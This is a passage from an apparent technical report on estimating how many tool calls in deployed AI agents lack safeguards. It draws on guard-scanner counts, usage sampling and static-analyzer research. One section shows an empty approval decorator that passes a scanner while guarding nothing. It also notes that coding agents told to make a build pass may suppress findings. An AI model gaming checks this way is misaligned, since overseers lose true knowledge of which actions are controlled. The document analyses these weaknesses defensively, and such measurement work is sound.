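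Whatever the success rate, the servers that run are skewed toward those that need little setup. A calculator can start on any machine, but a refund server may need a payment account, a customer database and a valid key. Dynamic tests of published code can therefore miss the servers whose mistakes would do the most harm.

Tan and colleagues tested the 35 working servers in more depth by planting unique strings in files, settings and tool-call arguments. They checked whether any appeared in the text that a server returns to the model. Of the 33 servers that ran again, 12 returned at least one planted string. Some of these results are harmless. For example, one server only repeated the tester's input in an error message.

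For safety, this test excluded tools whose names or descriptions suggested that they delete, write, run or deploy something. Guard scanners count calls to these kinds of tools, so the results provide little evidence about whether such calls have guards.

In the test, four of the 33 servers showed network activity although nothing in their descriptions suggested it. Another 14 had tools described as using the network, but the test triggered no network activity from them. Reading the code and descriptions produced a list of tools for 71 repositories, about twice as many as the researchers could run.

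### The calls that agents make

Records of actual use exclude code that nobody runs. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through the company's public API. Claude, the company's model, classified each call using the accompanying instructions and conversation. It labeled 80 percent of the calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval. In 73 percent, a human appeared to be involved in some way.

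These figures seem to contradict Guarnelli's scans, which found no visible guard for 76 percent of calls in Python repositories and 83 percent in TypeScript code. But the scans count places in code, while Anthropic counted calls made. Suppose a support agent's program contains ten functions that affect the outside world:

| Function | Visible guard | Calls in one week |
|---|---|---|
| Send a reply | Yes | 800 |
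| Issue a refund | Yes | 150 |
| Eight other functions | No | 50 in total |

A scanner would report that 80 percent of these functions have no visible guard, yet 95 percent of the week's calls went through a function that has one. Another company could run the same program mainly to update customer records and make 900 of its 1,000 calls through one of the eight unguarded functions. The scan result would be the same, but at least 90 percent of that company's calls would have no visible guard.

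The two sources also define protection differently. Anthropic's 80 percent figure counts a call as safeguarded if the agent that made it has at least one safeguard, so an unchecked refund would count if the same agent needed approval to delete a file. Anthropic's sample also includes calls that only read information, which the scans leave out. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, so the figures may not hold for agents that handle payments.

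Claude's classifications can overstate or understate human involvement. In Anthropic's checks, Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the company treats 73 percent as an upper limit. Claude also saw only the text sent to the API, so it could have missed a gateway or a human review later in the process. Human involvement fell from 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks to 67 percent on complex ones.

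Even when most calls have a safeguard, the most serious ones may not. Claude judged 0.8 percent of the sampled actions, or about 8,000 calls, to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 200,000 calls came from agents with no apparent safeguard. The published totals do not show how many calls belong to both groups, so it is possible that every irreversible call had a safeguard or that none did.

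## Turning a count into an estimate for one deployment

Anyone who runs an agent can find out things about it that no public dataset contains, such as which version is in use and which calls the company's gateway refuses. With that information, a scanner's count can become an estimate of how many tool calls are unprotected in one installation. The main part of the estimate is a multiplication:

unprotected calls among those flagged = *F* × *r* × (1 − *c*)

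Here *F* is the number of calls the scanner flags, and *r* is the share of them that are real and reachable. A call is real and reachable if it has the reported effect, the code has no guard, and the model can trigger the call in this installation. The share of real and reachable calls that an outside guard covers is *c*.

### The procedure

1. Pin the commit, meaning the exact saved version of the repository that runs in production. It may be older than the newest one. Record the scanner's version too, because its rules change.
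2. Publish the definition of a guard before the scan, and name the harm that the guard has to prevent. Otherwise someone can later pick whichever definition gives the most convenient count.
3. Run the scan, and add back any calls that comments or settings exempt.
4. Check a random sample of the findings. Let a program draw it, because neighbouring entries in a report often come from the same file and share the same errors.
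5. Draw a random sample of the real, reachable calls and trace each one from the code to the service that carries it out. Count a call as covered only if a guard on that path refuses a forbidden request, either in a test or in the logs.
6. Plant dangerous calls in a copy of the repository and see how many the scanner finds.
7. Report a range, together with the inputs behind it.

### An example with invented inputs

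Suppose a scanner flags 553 calls in a company's agent, the same number as in Guarnelli's three codebases. The other inputs are invented. The company checks 100 of the flagged calls and judges 80 real and reachable, so it expects about 553 × 0.80 = 442 such calls in all.

If the company knows nothing about the guards outside the code, the number of unprotected calls could be anywhere from 0 to 442, because a gateway might refuse every harmful request or there might be no gateway. Reading the code more carefully would make the 442 more accurate but could not raise the lower end above zero.

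The company therefore traces a random sample of 50 of the 80 real calls and finds that outside guards cover 30 of them. The other 20 are 40 percent of the sample, which gives an estimate of about 177 unprotected calls (442 × 0.40).

Another sample of 50 would probably have given a somewhat different share. The Wilson interval, which NIST's *Confidence intervals* describes, gives a range for the true share:

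(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.6, *n* = 50 and *z* = 1.96, the value for 95 percent confidence, the covered share lies between 46 and 72 percent. Therefore, roughly 122 to 238 of the company's flagged calls are unprotected.

This range is calculated as if the 442 were exact, but that number also comes from a sample. The same formula gives a range of 71 to 87 percent for the share of real findings. Multiplying the two low ends together and the two high ends together gives a cautious range of 109 to 258.

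Resampling can combine the two errors more precisely. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers, used it on a similar problem. The study redrew its data 10,000 times, recalculated the result each time, and reported the middle 95 percent of the results. It redrew whole papers because comparisons within one paper are not independent. Tool calls behind the same gateway aren't independent either. If the 50 traced calls pass through only five gateways, and each gateway covers all of its calls or none, the company's range should be much wider because it has in effect made only five observations.

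The number of findings to check depends on how precise an estimate the company needs. *Quieting the Static* (Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis, 2023), a study of suppressed warnings, used a standard sample-size formula that assumes the worst case, an even split. For 553 findings, the formula requires a sample of 227 for a margin of error of five percentage points, or 82 for a margin of ten.

Some traces will end without an answer because nobody knows who owns a rule or whether it is active. Suppose this happened with eight of the 20 calls the company counted as uncovered. If guards turned out to cover all eight, the estimate would fall from 177 to 106, so the company should report both figures. Even if all 50 traced calls had been covered, up to about 3 in 50 calls overall could still be uncovered, or about 27 of the 442.

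### Why not correct the percentage directly

Medical researchers often correct the results of an imperfect test with the Rogan–Gladen formula, which needs no tracing of individual cases once the test's error rates are known:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Specificity is the share of harmless cases that the test does not flag. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) applied the formula to a scan that flagged 26.1 percent of agent skills as vulnerable. In a validation sample of 200 skills, the scanner had a recall of 82.5 percent and a specificity of 94.2 percent. The correction raised the share only slightly, to 26.5 percent.

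The formula works poorly for a scanner that flags most protected calls. Take a scanner with a recall of 95 percent and a specificity of 20 percent that flags 83 percent of all calls. The formula gives a true share of 0.03/0.15, or 20 percent. If the specificity is really 25 percent, the formula gives 0.08/0.20, or 40 percent, so a five-point change in specificity doubles the estimate. Tracing a sample of the flagged calls avoids this problem because it measures the uncovered share directly.

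### Calls missing from the flagged list

The 177 leaves out calls whose in-code guards don't work, and calls that the scanner never found. The full estimate has a term for each:

all unprotected calls = *F* × *r* × (1 − *c*) + *G* × *w* + *N*

*G* is the number of calls the scanner marks as guarded. *w* is the share of those calls that are real and reachable but unprotected, because the guard does not work and no outside guard covers them. *N* is the number of unprotected calls the scanner never found.

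Suppose the scanner marks 116 calls as guarded. The company tests 50 of them and finds that six, or 12 percent, are unprotected. Applying that rate to all 116 adds about 14 calls, which brings the total to 191.

The company then plants 40 dangerous calls in a copy of its code, and the scanner finds 32. If it finds real unprotected calls at the same 80 percent rate, the total is 191/0.80 = 239, so *N* is 48. With only 40 planted cases, the scanner's true recall could be from about 65 to 90 percent, which puts *N* between 22 and 102.

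The choice of planted cases matters more than this arithmetic. If the team copies lines from the scanner's documentation, the scanner will probably find them all. The cases should imitate how the team writes code, with payments inside helper functions, database models that pass through another file, and tools from remote servers. Even then, the test measures recall only for the kinds of mistake someone thought to plant.

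A low count from a checker with low recall provides almost no reassurance. *Catching One in Five* (2026) estimates a recall of roughly 20 percent for a language model that checks the work of agents handling transactions. The checker reported no defects in one set of conversations. The study concludes that a near-zero rate from such a checker is uninformative about the true rate.

### Another installation needs its own estimate

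A second company that runs the same commit can reuse the first company's notes on whether each flagged line really issues a refund, because that depends only on the code. It still has to check whether its model can reach each line and which outside guards apply. If the same calls are reachable and it has no outside guards, its figure is 442 instead of 177.

The chance that an agent will misuse an unprotected call also varies. Anthropic says an agent's behaviour depends on the model, the harness, the tools and the environment, and notes that a poorly configured harness can expose a well-trained model. The first company's estimate can also become outdated. If an administrator switches the gateway to log-only mode, the number of unprotected calls can rise within a minute, but the next scan will still return 553.

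### Weighting the calls

An estimate of 177 unprotected calls still counts a saved draft and a wire transfer equally. To compare two programs, a company needs to weight each call by whether the model can reach it, how often it runs, and how much of the damage is irreversible. In the invented example below, no guard covers any function, and one in every 100 calls is wrong.

| Program | Flagged functions | Calls a week by the model | Lasting loss per wrong call | Expected loss a week |
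|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 administrative scripts | 0 (out of reach) | $500 | $0 |
| A | 10 that edit drafts | 2,000 | $0.50 | $10 |
| B | 4 that send emails | 100 | $5 | $5 |
| B | 1 that issues refunds | 400 | $50 | $200 |

Program A has 60 flagged functions and an expected loss of $10 a week, while program B has five and an expected loss of $205. The rate of wrong calls is the least certain input, but program A's rate would have to be more than 20 times program B's for program A to have the higher expected loss.

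Frequencies taken from logs can be misleading. Anthropic notes that a sample of individual tool calls overrepresents work that takes many steps, such as repeated edits to one file. Logs can also miss rare calls. If an agent deletes a database once a year, a month of logs will probably not include a deletion. But if one in 100 deletions is wrong and a wrong deletion costs $500,000, the expected loss is about $96 a week, far more than program A's total.

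Reversibility is hard to judge from a tool's name. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 tools on 20 MCP servers into five classes, from R0 for the least consequential to R4 for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending content to outsiders. A tool's class can change with its arguments and the installation. An action can be undone exactly only if someone recorded the earlier state, the agent or its user has the right to write it back, and no outsider has seen the change. In one of their experiments, restoring a file from a saved copy erased edits that someone else had made in the meantime.

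These ratings are difficult even for people who study the question. Sufi, with help from an AI system, later reviewed 148 of the draft ratings: 75 stayed the same, 67 moved to a less reversible class, and six moved to a more reversible one. The direction of the changes suggests that a first guess may be too optimistic, though the review was not an independent check.

Teams without loss figures sometimes use fixed weights. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives a tool 0.5 points if it only reads internal data, 1 if it reads from an outside service, 2.5 if it makes reversible changes and 5 if it makes irreversible ones. It warns against simply adding up the points. The total for 24 tools that only read internal data would be 12, compared with 10 for two tools that send wire transfers. A company can avoid this problem by ranking irreversible calls separately, so that no number of other tools can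 outrank them.

### Inventories, comparisons and build checks

A scan has several uses that don't require an estimate of unprotected calls. It lists the places where an agent's code can change something, which helps a reviewer who has never seen the program. Guarnelli's scanner can write this list to a file, `toolcalls.yaml`. The team stores the file with its code, so a new capability shows up as a changed line when someone reviews an update.

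An inventory misleads readers who take it for a complete list or treat its length as a grade. It can also be too long to help a reviewer decide what to check first. Of the 669 calls in Guarnelli's TypeScript scan, 465 are labeled as high-stakes operations that lack a confirmation step, so filtering by that label still leaves about 70 percent of the list. A reviewer would do better to start with the calls that are both reachable and irreversible.

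Comparing two versions of the same program is more reliable than comparing two programs, because many of the scanner's mistakes occur in both versions and cancel out. The team has to scan both versions with the same release of the scanner, or a change in the rules will look like a change in the code. Reorganizing code can also change the count. For example, if a developer moves a check into a helper function that the scanner does not follow, the count rises although the program behaves as before. Comparing the two lists of unguarded calls line by line is safer than comparing percentages, which can fall because someone added 50 harmless functions with guards.

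A build check runs the scan whenever a developer proposes a change, and can reject the change. Guarnelli's scanner has an option that fails the build if any call lacks a guard, which would block every change to a program that already has 553 unguarded calls. ThreeMoonsLab's Agents Shipgate lets a team save its reviewed findings as a baseline and fail the build only on new ones. If Agents Shipgate cannot read the earlier version it needs for comparison, it returns "unknown" and exits with an error, so a broken comparison does not count as a pass.

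A baseline makes it easy to forget old findings, and it can also hide new dangers in old code. For example, a developer might take an unguarded function that only administrators use and register it as a tool for the model. If the scanner had already flagged the function, the change adds no new finding. A build check also won't detect that someone has removed a rule from the gateway, because nothing in the repository has changed.

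### Passing the scan without protecting the call

Once a failed scan can block a release, developers have a reason to satisfy the scanner in the cheapest way. This code does so:

```python
def requires_approval(func):
    return func

@tool
@requires_approval
def delete_export(path):
    os.remove(path)
```

The decorator returns the function unchanged, so nobody approves anything. Under its documented rules, *aigis* would still accept the tool, because it matches tools by the decorator's name. With *diplomat-agent*, a developer could reduce the share of unguarded functions to zero by adding a retry limit to each one. If those functions had made no retries before, the change would add a risk of duplicate payments.

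A coding agent told to make the build pass may silence a finding even if no developer intends to cheat, because that is usually easier than building an approval step. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an AI system that classifies each warning from a code analyzer, then either repairs the code or suppresses the warning. The system is prompted to prefer a comment that covers a single line over an annotation that covers a whole class, because the annotation could also hide warnings about code added later.

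The best defence is a test that sends each guard a forbidden request and fails if the request goes through. The empty decorator above would fail this test. A team can also require a second person to approve any change to the guards or the list of exemptions.

### Exemptions that outlive their reasons

Exemptions are necessary because a scanner that cannot detect a gateway will otherwise report the same protected calls on every scan. But a `checked:ok` comment stays in the code even if the company later removes the gateway.

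Research on ordinary code analyzers suggests that many such comments will go stale. *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined ten Python projects that use the analyzer Pylint. Of 1,873 suppressions, 952 (50.8 percent) no longer hid any warning. Projects generally accumulated suppressions over time, and developers often removed them only as a side effect of other code changes.

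A suppression can also hide problems that arise after it is written. Hu and colleagues traced 1,537 suppressions through their projects' histories and found 59 that later hid additional warnings. One comment at the top of a file originally covered three warnings and later hid 56 more, all at least 264 lines further down. Of the 59 suppressions, 34 were comments covering a whole file and only four were comments covering a single line. An exemption for a tool call should therefore apply only to that call.

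Hu and colleagues also sorted suppressions by subject in a wider set of 46 Python projects. Conventions such as naming and style were the largest group, at 35.5 percent, while security accounted for only 0.5 percent, so developers might take more care with a missing guard. Evidence from security work gives little reason to expect this, though. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) studied nine years of changes to Sigma, a public collection of rules that detect attacks in computer logs. When a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers add an exclusion for the harmless case. They added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7 percent were still in force after three years. Exclusions lasted just as long in rules that were the collection's only protection against an attack technique.

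An exemption is also weak evidence that the scanner was wrong. Liargkovas and colleagues examined samples of suppressed warnings in Java projects and classed only 4 to 5 percent as false positives. Another 27 to 34 percent were correct warnings about work developers had put off. Hu and colleagues classed about 34 percent as false positives, but found that in another 27 percent of cases developers accepted the warning and chose not to act on it. A company that treated every exempted call as a false alarm would set *r* too low and underestimate its unprotected calls.

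Pylint's *useless-suppression* check (I0021), which is off by default, finds exemptions that no longer hide anything. For an agent, an exemption is more dangerous when it still hides a real finding after the guard outside the code is gone, and no check of the code alone can detect that. Each exemption should therefore name the guard it relies on, an owner and an expiry date. On that date, the owner can send a request that the guard should refuse, and delete the exemption if the request goes through.

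## Whether analyzer warnings predict exploits in ordinary software

Researchers have tested static analyzers on ordinary programs, such as web servers and image libraries, for more than twenty years. Many of these programs have long public records of security flaws, so researchers can compare an analyzer's warnings with the flaws found later. This work bears on four questions, and an analyzer can do well on one and badly on another. The questions are whether analyzers find flaws that exist, whether code with more warnings is worse, whether anyone could exploit the findings, and which flaws attackers use.

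### Finding flaws that exist

Most tests start from the CVE list, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers* (Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner, 2022) tested six analyzers on 27 C and C++ programs with 192 known vulnerabilities. Five of the analyzers were free, and the sixth was an unnamed commercial product.

The results depend heavily on what counts as finding a vulnerability. One flaw can affect several functions, and a warning in the right function can name the wrong kind of flaw. Lipp and colleagues therefore applied four rules:

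| What counts as finding a vulnerability | Missed by the best analyzer | Missed by the best combination |
|---|---|---|
| Any warning in at least one affected function | 47% | 30% |
| A warning of the right general type in at least one affected function | 70% | 57% |
| Any warning in every affected function | 64% | 43% |
| A warning of the right general type in every affected function | 80% | 69% |

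The combined analyzers found more vulnerabilities, but they also flagged another 15 percent of all functions. The programs have 55,203 functions, so a reviewer would have about 8,300 more to read. Under the loosest rule, the combined analyzers found 34 more vulnerabilities than the best single analyzer, or one for about every 240 extra functions.

More elaborate analysis did not always help. Flawfinder, which only matches patterns such as calls to risky functions, found about as many vulnerabilities as CodeQL under the first two rules and flagged fewer functions. The comparison puts CodeQL at a slight disadvantage, because it scored zero on one group of programs after producing no results in more than two weeks.

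Analyzers look better on artificial test code than on real programs. Infer, Meta's analyzer, found 79 percent of the flaws in an earlier test on short programs with planted bugs, but it was among the weakest of the six on real programs. But analyzers can miss planted bugs too. *An Extensive Comparison of Static Application Security Testing Tools* (Esposito, Falaschi and Falessi, 2024) tested eight analyzers on artificial Java code containing 112 types of weakness. The warnings were mostly right, but the analyzers found no examples of most types.

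*Comparison and Evaluation on Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools for Java* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested seven analyzers on 165 vulnerabilities from 63 real Java projects. It reports a detection rate of only 12.7 percent, and all seven tools together missed 70.9 percent of the vulnerabilities.

Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Static Analysis Tools for Secure Code Review*, tested analyzers at an earlier stage, when a colleague reviews a developer's proposed change. They collected 815 changes that contributed to 319 vulnerabilities in 92 C and C++ projects. Flawfinder produced a warning in at least one vulnerable function for 52 percent of the changes, and five analyzers together did so for 78 percent.

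However, at least 76 percent of the warnings in vulnerable functions were unrelated to the vulnerability. Such a warning may still help by leading a reviewer to the right function. Charoenwet and colleagues simulated reviewers who have time to read only a quarter of the changed code and start with the functions that have warnings. This produced modest gains of up to 12 percent in precision and up to 5.6 percent in recall.

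### Warnings before and after a fix

If a warning concerns a vulnerability, it should disappear once a developer fixes the flaw. Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, applied this idea to 20,000 snapshots from 1,116 C and C++ projects, half with a known vulnerability and half with the fix. They counted warnings only in files that the fix had changed.

| Analyzer | Vulnerable snapshots flagged | Fixed snapshots flagged |
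|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, 2021 release | 7.1% | 7.5% |
| CodeQL, 2026 release | 20.7% | 21.3% |
| Infer, 2024 release | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Infer, 2026 release | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| Semgrep | 46.5% | 47.9% |

Only the 2024 release of Infer flagged clearly more vulnerable snapshots than fixed ones. Semgrep flagged 46.5 percent of the vulnerable snapshots, but this doesn't show that it detected the vulnerabilities, because it did not flag clearly fewer of the fixed snapshots.

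Tang and colleagues also compared the number of warnings using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen vulnerable snapshot has more warnings than a randomly chosen fixed one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the analyzers scored between 0.495 and 0.526.

CodeQL's F1 score rose from 0.12 with its 2021 release to 0.29 with its 2026 release. This does not show a large improvement, because the newer release mainly flags more code, both vulnerable and non-vulnerable. The researchers also changed the rules and how CodeQL read the code, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of upgrading.

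In one example, the 2021 release of CodeQL flagged a vulnerable 2019 snapshot of HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic among servers, and did not flag the fixed snapshot. However, its warnings were in a different file from the one the developers had repaired, so it may not have detected the vulnerability itself.

This test is harsh in one respect, because a fix often changes only a few lines. Most warnings elsewhere in the file stay the same, and some of them may point to other real flaws. The results are strong evidence that a warning count does not reveal whether developers have fixed a particular flaw, but they don't address whether badly written projects have more warnings than well-written ones.

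### Warnings compared with working exploits

An exploit is a working attack on a vulnerability and gives a firmer test than a label in a database. Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A.S.E 2.0*, started with 144 published vulnerabilities from 51 open-source projects. For each one, they removed the vulnerable code and asked six language models to rewrite it, without mentioning security. Then they ran functional tests on each new version and attacked it with an exploit for the original flaw.

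The researchers used CodeQL and a second analyzer, Joern, to scan the 28,984 versions that passed the functional tests. They searched only for the type of weakness in question and counted an alarm only if it involved the rewritten code.

| | Exploit succeeds | Exploit fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 13,167 | 1,901 | 15,068 |
| No alarm | 8,778 | 5,138 | 13,916 |
| Total | 21,945 | 7,039 | 28,984 |

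The alarms had a precision of 87 percent (13,167 of 15,068) and a recall of 60 percent (13,167 of 21,945). The precision was high mainly because the exploit worked against 76 percent of all versions. An alarm raised the probability that the exploit worked from 76 to 87 percent, and without an alarm it was still 63 percent.

The analyzers flagged 60 percent of the exploitable versions and 27 percent of the others. An alarm therefore multiplies the odds that the code is exploitable by 0.60/0.27, or about 2.2. Suppose these rates also held for a company's code, of which only 5 percent is exploitable. The precision would then be

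(0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.27) = 0.10

so nine out of ten alarms would be false. Code without an alarm would be exploitable about 3 percent of the time. A company that quoted the 87 percent figure for its own scan would be badly wrong.

The exploits also missed some vulnerable code. For 40 of the tasks, Yu and colleagues wrote variants of the original attack, and these succeeded against 7.3 percent of the versions that had resisted it. Some warnings that look like false alarms in the table may therefore be correct.

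The same analyzers flagged 83 percent of the vulnerable versions of the original programs and only 13 percent of the fixed ones. This is far better than anything Tang and colleagues found, probably because Yu and colleagues searched for one known type of flaw in one known place, while Tang and colleagues counted every security warning in the changed files. Analyzers seem more useful for checking a specific suspicion than for producing a total count of warnings.

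Yu and colleagues also compared 13 ways of selecting code from the project to show the language model, and which one looked best depended on whether the output was tested with analyzers or exploits. The two rankings agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.56. According to them, scoring with analyzers alone would have favoured methods whose output merely contains defensive patterns.

### Whether more warnings mark worse code

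A warning count could be useful even if many warnings are wrong, as long as bad code gets more of them. An early Microsoft study, *Static Analysis Tools as Early Indicators of Pre-Release Defect Density* (Nagappan and Ball, 2005), found that Windows Server 2003 components with more warnings per line tended to have more defects detected in testing before release. A statistical model based on the warnings classified components as high or low quality with 83 percent accuracy.

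Those defects included bugs of every kind, and most of them may not matter to an attacker. In *Prioritizing Software Security Fortification through Code-Level Metrics*, Gegick, Williams and colleagues (2008) predicted which components of a commercial telecommunications system were prone to attack. Their model combined warning density, the amount of recent code change and code size, so its success does not show how well warnings alone would identify those components.

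Walden and Doyle (2012) extended the idea from components to whole applications. Their indicator, SAVI, combines several kinds of static analysis data to rank open-source applications by likely vulnerability. It is meant for buyers who have the code but no other information about its security.

The largest effects come from comparisons within one product. In *Are automated static analysis tools worth it?*, Trautsch, Herbold and Grabowski (2021) tested a finer comparison across 23 open-source Java projects. They ran the analyzer PMD on the projects' full histories, which include 146,783 file changes, and used 1,723 bugs whose fixes several researchers had checked line by line.

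For each change, they calculated the file's warning density (warnings per line of code) and subtracted the whole project's density. This let them compare files of different sizes from different projects and years.

Surprisingly, files in which developers introduced a bug had a median of 3.0 fewer warnings per 100 lines than their projects as a whole. Developers can introduce a new bug only in a file they change, and those files have fewer warnings than untouched ones because projects tend to remove warnings over time.

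The fairer comparison is with other files that developers were changing. Those had 4.4 fewer warnings per 100 lines than their projects, so the files with new bugs had slightly more warnings. But the difference was tiny, with an effect size (Cliff's delta) of 0.05. Ignoring ties, if you picked one change of each kind at random, the one that introduced a bug would have the higher warning density relative to its project about 52.5 percent of the time.

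Using only the 49 rules that a popular build tool enables by default, instead of all 314, raised the effect size to 0.10, or about 55 percent of pairs. That is still negligible by the usual standards, but it suggests that a short list of well-chosen rules is a better indicator of quality than a long one.

These results are compatible with Microsoft's. Many of PMD's rules concern style and readability, and Trautsch and colleagues looked at a single file at a single moment, while Nagappan and Ball compared large components of one product. Differences between large components may be easier to detect because random variation between files averages out. Still, warning density is not a reliable way to predict which file will be defective next.

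Comparing different projects is even harder. In *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, Zahan and colleagues (2023) tried to predict the number of reported vulnerabilities in npm and PyPI packages using OpenSSF Scorecard, a program that automatically rates a project's security practices, such as code review. Their models explained only 9 to 12 percent of the variation, and packages with higher overall scores had more reported vulnerabilities.

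Good practices are unlikely to cause vulnerabilities. A widely used package with careful maintainers probably has more people looking for flaws and reporting them, while flaws in an abandoned package can go unnoticed for years. The number of reported vulnerabilities therefore depends on how closely people examine a package as well as how secure it is. The same problem would affect any study that compared agent scans with public vulnerability reports.

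### Whether the findings are exploitable

A correct warning may still describe a flaw that nobody can exploit, such as unchecked text entering a database query in code that never runs. Hermann, Peldszus and Berger (2026), in *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities*, reviewed papers on 246 static security analyzers. In 11.8 percent of the papers, the researchers claimed to have found exploitable vulnerabilities, and in 18.3 percent they reported vulnerabilities that developers had confirmed or that had received a CVE number.

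The first figure is the share of papers with exploitable findings, about 29 of 246, not the share of findings that are exploitable. A paper with one exploitable finding out of 1,000 would count the same as a paper with ten out of ten. Papers whose researchers never tried an exploit count as having no exploitable findings, as do papers whose researchers tried and failed.

Researchers often appear not to try exploiting the vulnerabilities they find. In their evaluations, 182 of the papers counted detected vulnerabilities, 43 measured precision, 39 measured recall, and only one measured exploitability. Only 28 papers described the attacker they had in mind, and without that description it is hard to say what "exploitable" means. The 11.8 percent figure is therefore good evidence that researchers seldom test whether their findings can be exploited, but not a reliable estimate of how many can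 be.

A developer's confirmation doesn't prove that a flaw is exploitable either. Developers may fix a flaw because the repair is easy, without checking whether anyone could have exploited it. For findings in MCP servers, the manual reviews and sandbox tests by TrendAI and by Zha and colleagues provide more direct evidence, although the shares they report range from 4 to 83 percent.

### Which flaws attackers use

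Attackers ignore most of the vulnerabilities they could exploit. *Some Vulnerabilities Are Different Than Others* (Nayak et al., 2014) examined nearly 300 million attack reports from security software on more than six million computers. In each product studied, attackers exploited at most 35 percent of the known vulnerabilities. The share tended to fall in newer versions, partly because newer systems make flaws harder to exploit.

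These data come from computers that ran one company's security software and would omit any attack the software did not recognize, so the true shares may be higher. But they are very unlikely to be high enough to make the number of flaws in a product a good guide to the number of attacks.

Severity ratings do not reliably predict which vulnerabilities attackers will exploit. Most vulnerabilities on the CVE list have a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies*, Allodi and Massacci (2014) tested these scores with the case-control method, which doctors had used to link smoking and lung cancer. They compared vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited with similar ones that attackers had not.

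Fixing a vulnerability only because it had a high severity score was no better than choosing one at random. A published exploit was a significantly better sign of danger, and an exploit on criminal markets was the best sign. Both signs concern the tools available to attackers rather than the code itself.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses such signs to estimate, every day, the probability that attackers will try to exploit each published vulnerability within the next 30 days. Its inputs include published exploit code, online discussion, the affected vendor and properties of the flaw. The fourth version appeared in March 2025. The data for the third version, described in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs et al., 2023), included records of exploitation for only about 6 percent of published vulnerabilities.

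EPSS cannot score an agent scanner's findings, because a score requires a CVE number and a history of similar vulnerabilities. A missing approval step in one company's refund tool, for example, will normally have neither. EPSS also gives a vulnerability the same score everywhere, so a company still has to find out whether it runs the affected software and whether an attacker can reach that software.

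### Which organisations suffer a breach

Liu, Sarabi and colleagues (2015), in *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, predicted breaches without seeing the victims' source code. They collected 258 measurements that an outsider can make of an organisation's network. These included signs of poor management, such as misconfigured servers and faulty security certificates, and the amount of spam, phishing and scanning that came from the network. They trained a model on these measurements and more than 1,000 reported security incidents.

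Using only information gathered from outside the organisations, the model identified 90 percent of those that later had an incident and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the others. Faulty certificates could help predict breaches even if they don't cause them, because an organisation that neglects its certificates may neglect other things too.

If incidents are rare, a company that the model flags may still be unlikely to have one. Suppose 20 of 1,000 organisations will have an incident in the coming year. The model would flag 18 of them, along with 98 of the other 980. Only 18 of the 116 flagged organisations, or 16 percent, would have an incident. That is about eight times the overall rate, which could matter a great deal to an insurer.

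Reported incidents are also an incomplete record, because many organisations never detect or disclose a breach. The study did not compare its measurements with static scans of the same organisations, so it can't show which works better. It does show that how an organisation runs its systems provides useful information about risk that a scan of its code would miss.

### What carries over to agents

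A newer release of a guard scanner may flag more calls, as the newer CodeQL flagged more code, without getting better at distinguishing unprotected calls from protected ones.

Tang and colleagues' method could also test whether a scanner recognizes guards. A team can scan its code from before and after it added a guard and check whether the finding disappears. If the scanner reports the same result for both versions, it didn't recognize the guard. The method would not work for guards outside the code.

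The problem with old files that Trautsch and colleagues described will probably also recur in agent code, so a company comparing two agents' warning counts should first remove code that neither agent runs.

Analyzers also have trouble with unfamiliar libraries, which is a bad sign for scanning agent code, where frameworks change quickly. *An Empirical Study of False Negatives and Positives of Static Code Analyzers* (Cui, Xie and colleagues, 2024) examined 350 mistakes that the developers of three Java analyzers had confirmed and fixed. In 29 percent of cases, the analyzer did not handle some language feature or library. All three are mature products for a mature language, while a scanner for agents has to keep up with approval settings and tool declarations that a new release can rename.

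A scan can also fail unnoticed. Every Semgrep run in Tang and colleagues' study reported success, but in 79 percent of the cases the logs showed that Semgrep had failed to parse some code or had timed out. Anyone who gets a low count from a guard scanner should check how many files it read.

### A missing guard is an absence

Many of the analyzers in these studies check for code that is wrong no matter who runs the program, such as code that writes past the end of a block of memory. A call with no guard, however, is a mistake only if someone has decided that it needs one and nothing else provides it.

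Ordinary software has some flaws of this kind, and they are difficult for both analyzers and programmers. Yu and colleagues give the example of OpenEMR, a medical records system. A page for changing patients' records did not check for the required permission, so any user who could log in could use it. The page itself did not show which permission it needed. That information was in another file, and two similar pages had no check at all.

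When the language models were given only the page they had to repair, none of their 18 attempts was secure. When they were given other material, some attempts checked only that the user had logged in, and others required administrator rights, which would have locked out the doctors who needed the page. Even when the researchers supplied the relevant code, only 12 of 18 attempts were secure. Four of the six insecure attempts checked the permission after the program had processed the request, so a scanner that accepts any permission check in the function would pass them.

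The broader results are similar. Given only the file to repair, the models wrote secure code in 16 percent of attempts on memory flaws but 2 percent of attempts on access control. Research on analyzers has also paid less attention to access control. Of the 246 papers that Hermann and colleagues reviewed, 24 mention it, and nearly all the analyzers have their checks built into their code. Such an analyzer cannot check code against a company's own rules unless someone changes the analyzer.

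The recall figures for ordinary software therefore can't simply be applied to guard scanners. Lipp and colleagues could calculate recall because they had a list of 192 known vulnerabilities. To calculate recall for missing guards in agents, someone must first write down which calls need which checks, and that list will differ between companies.

### Harm without an attacker

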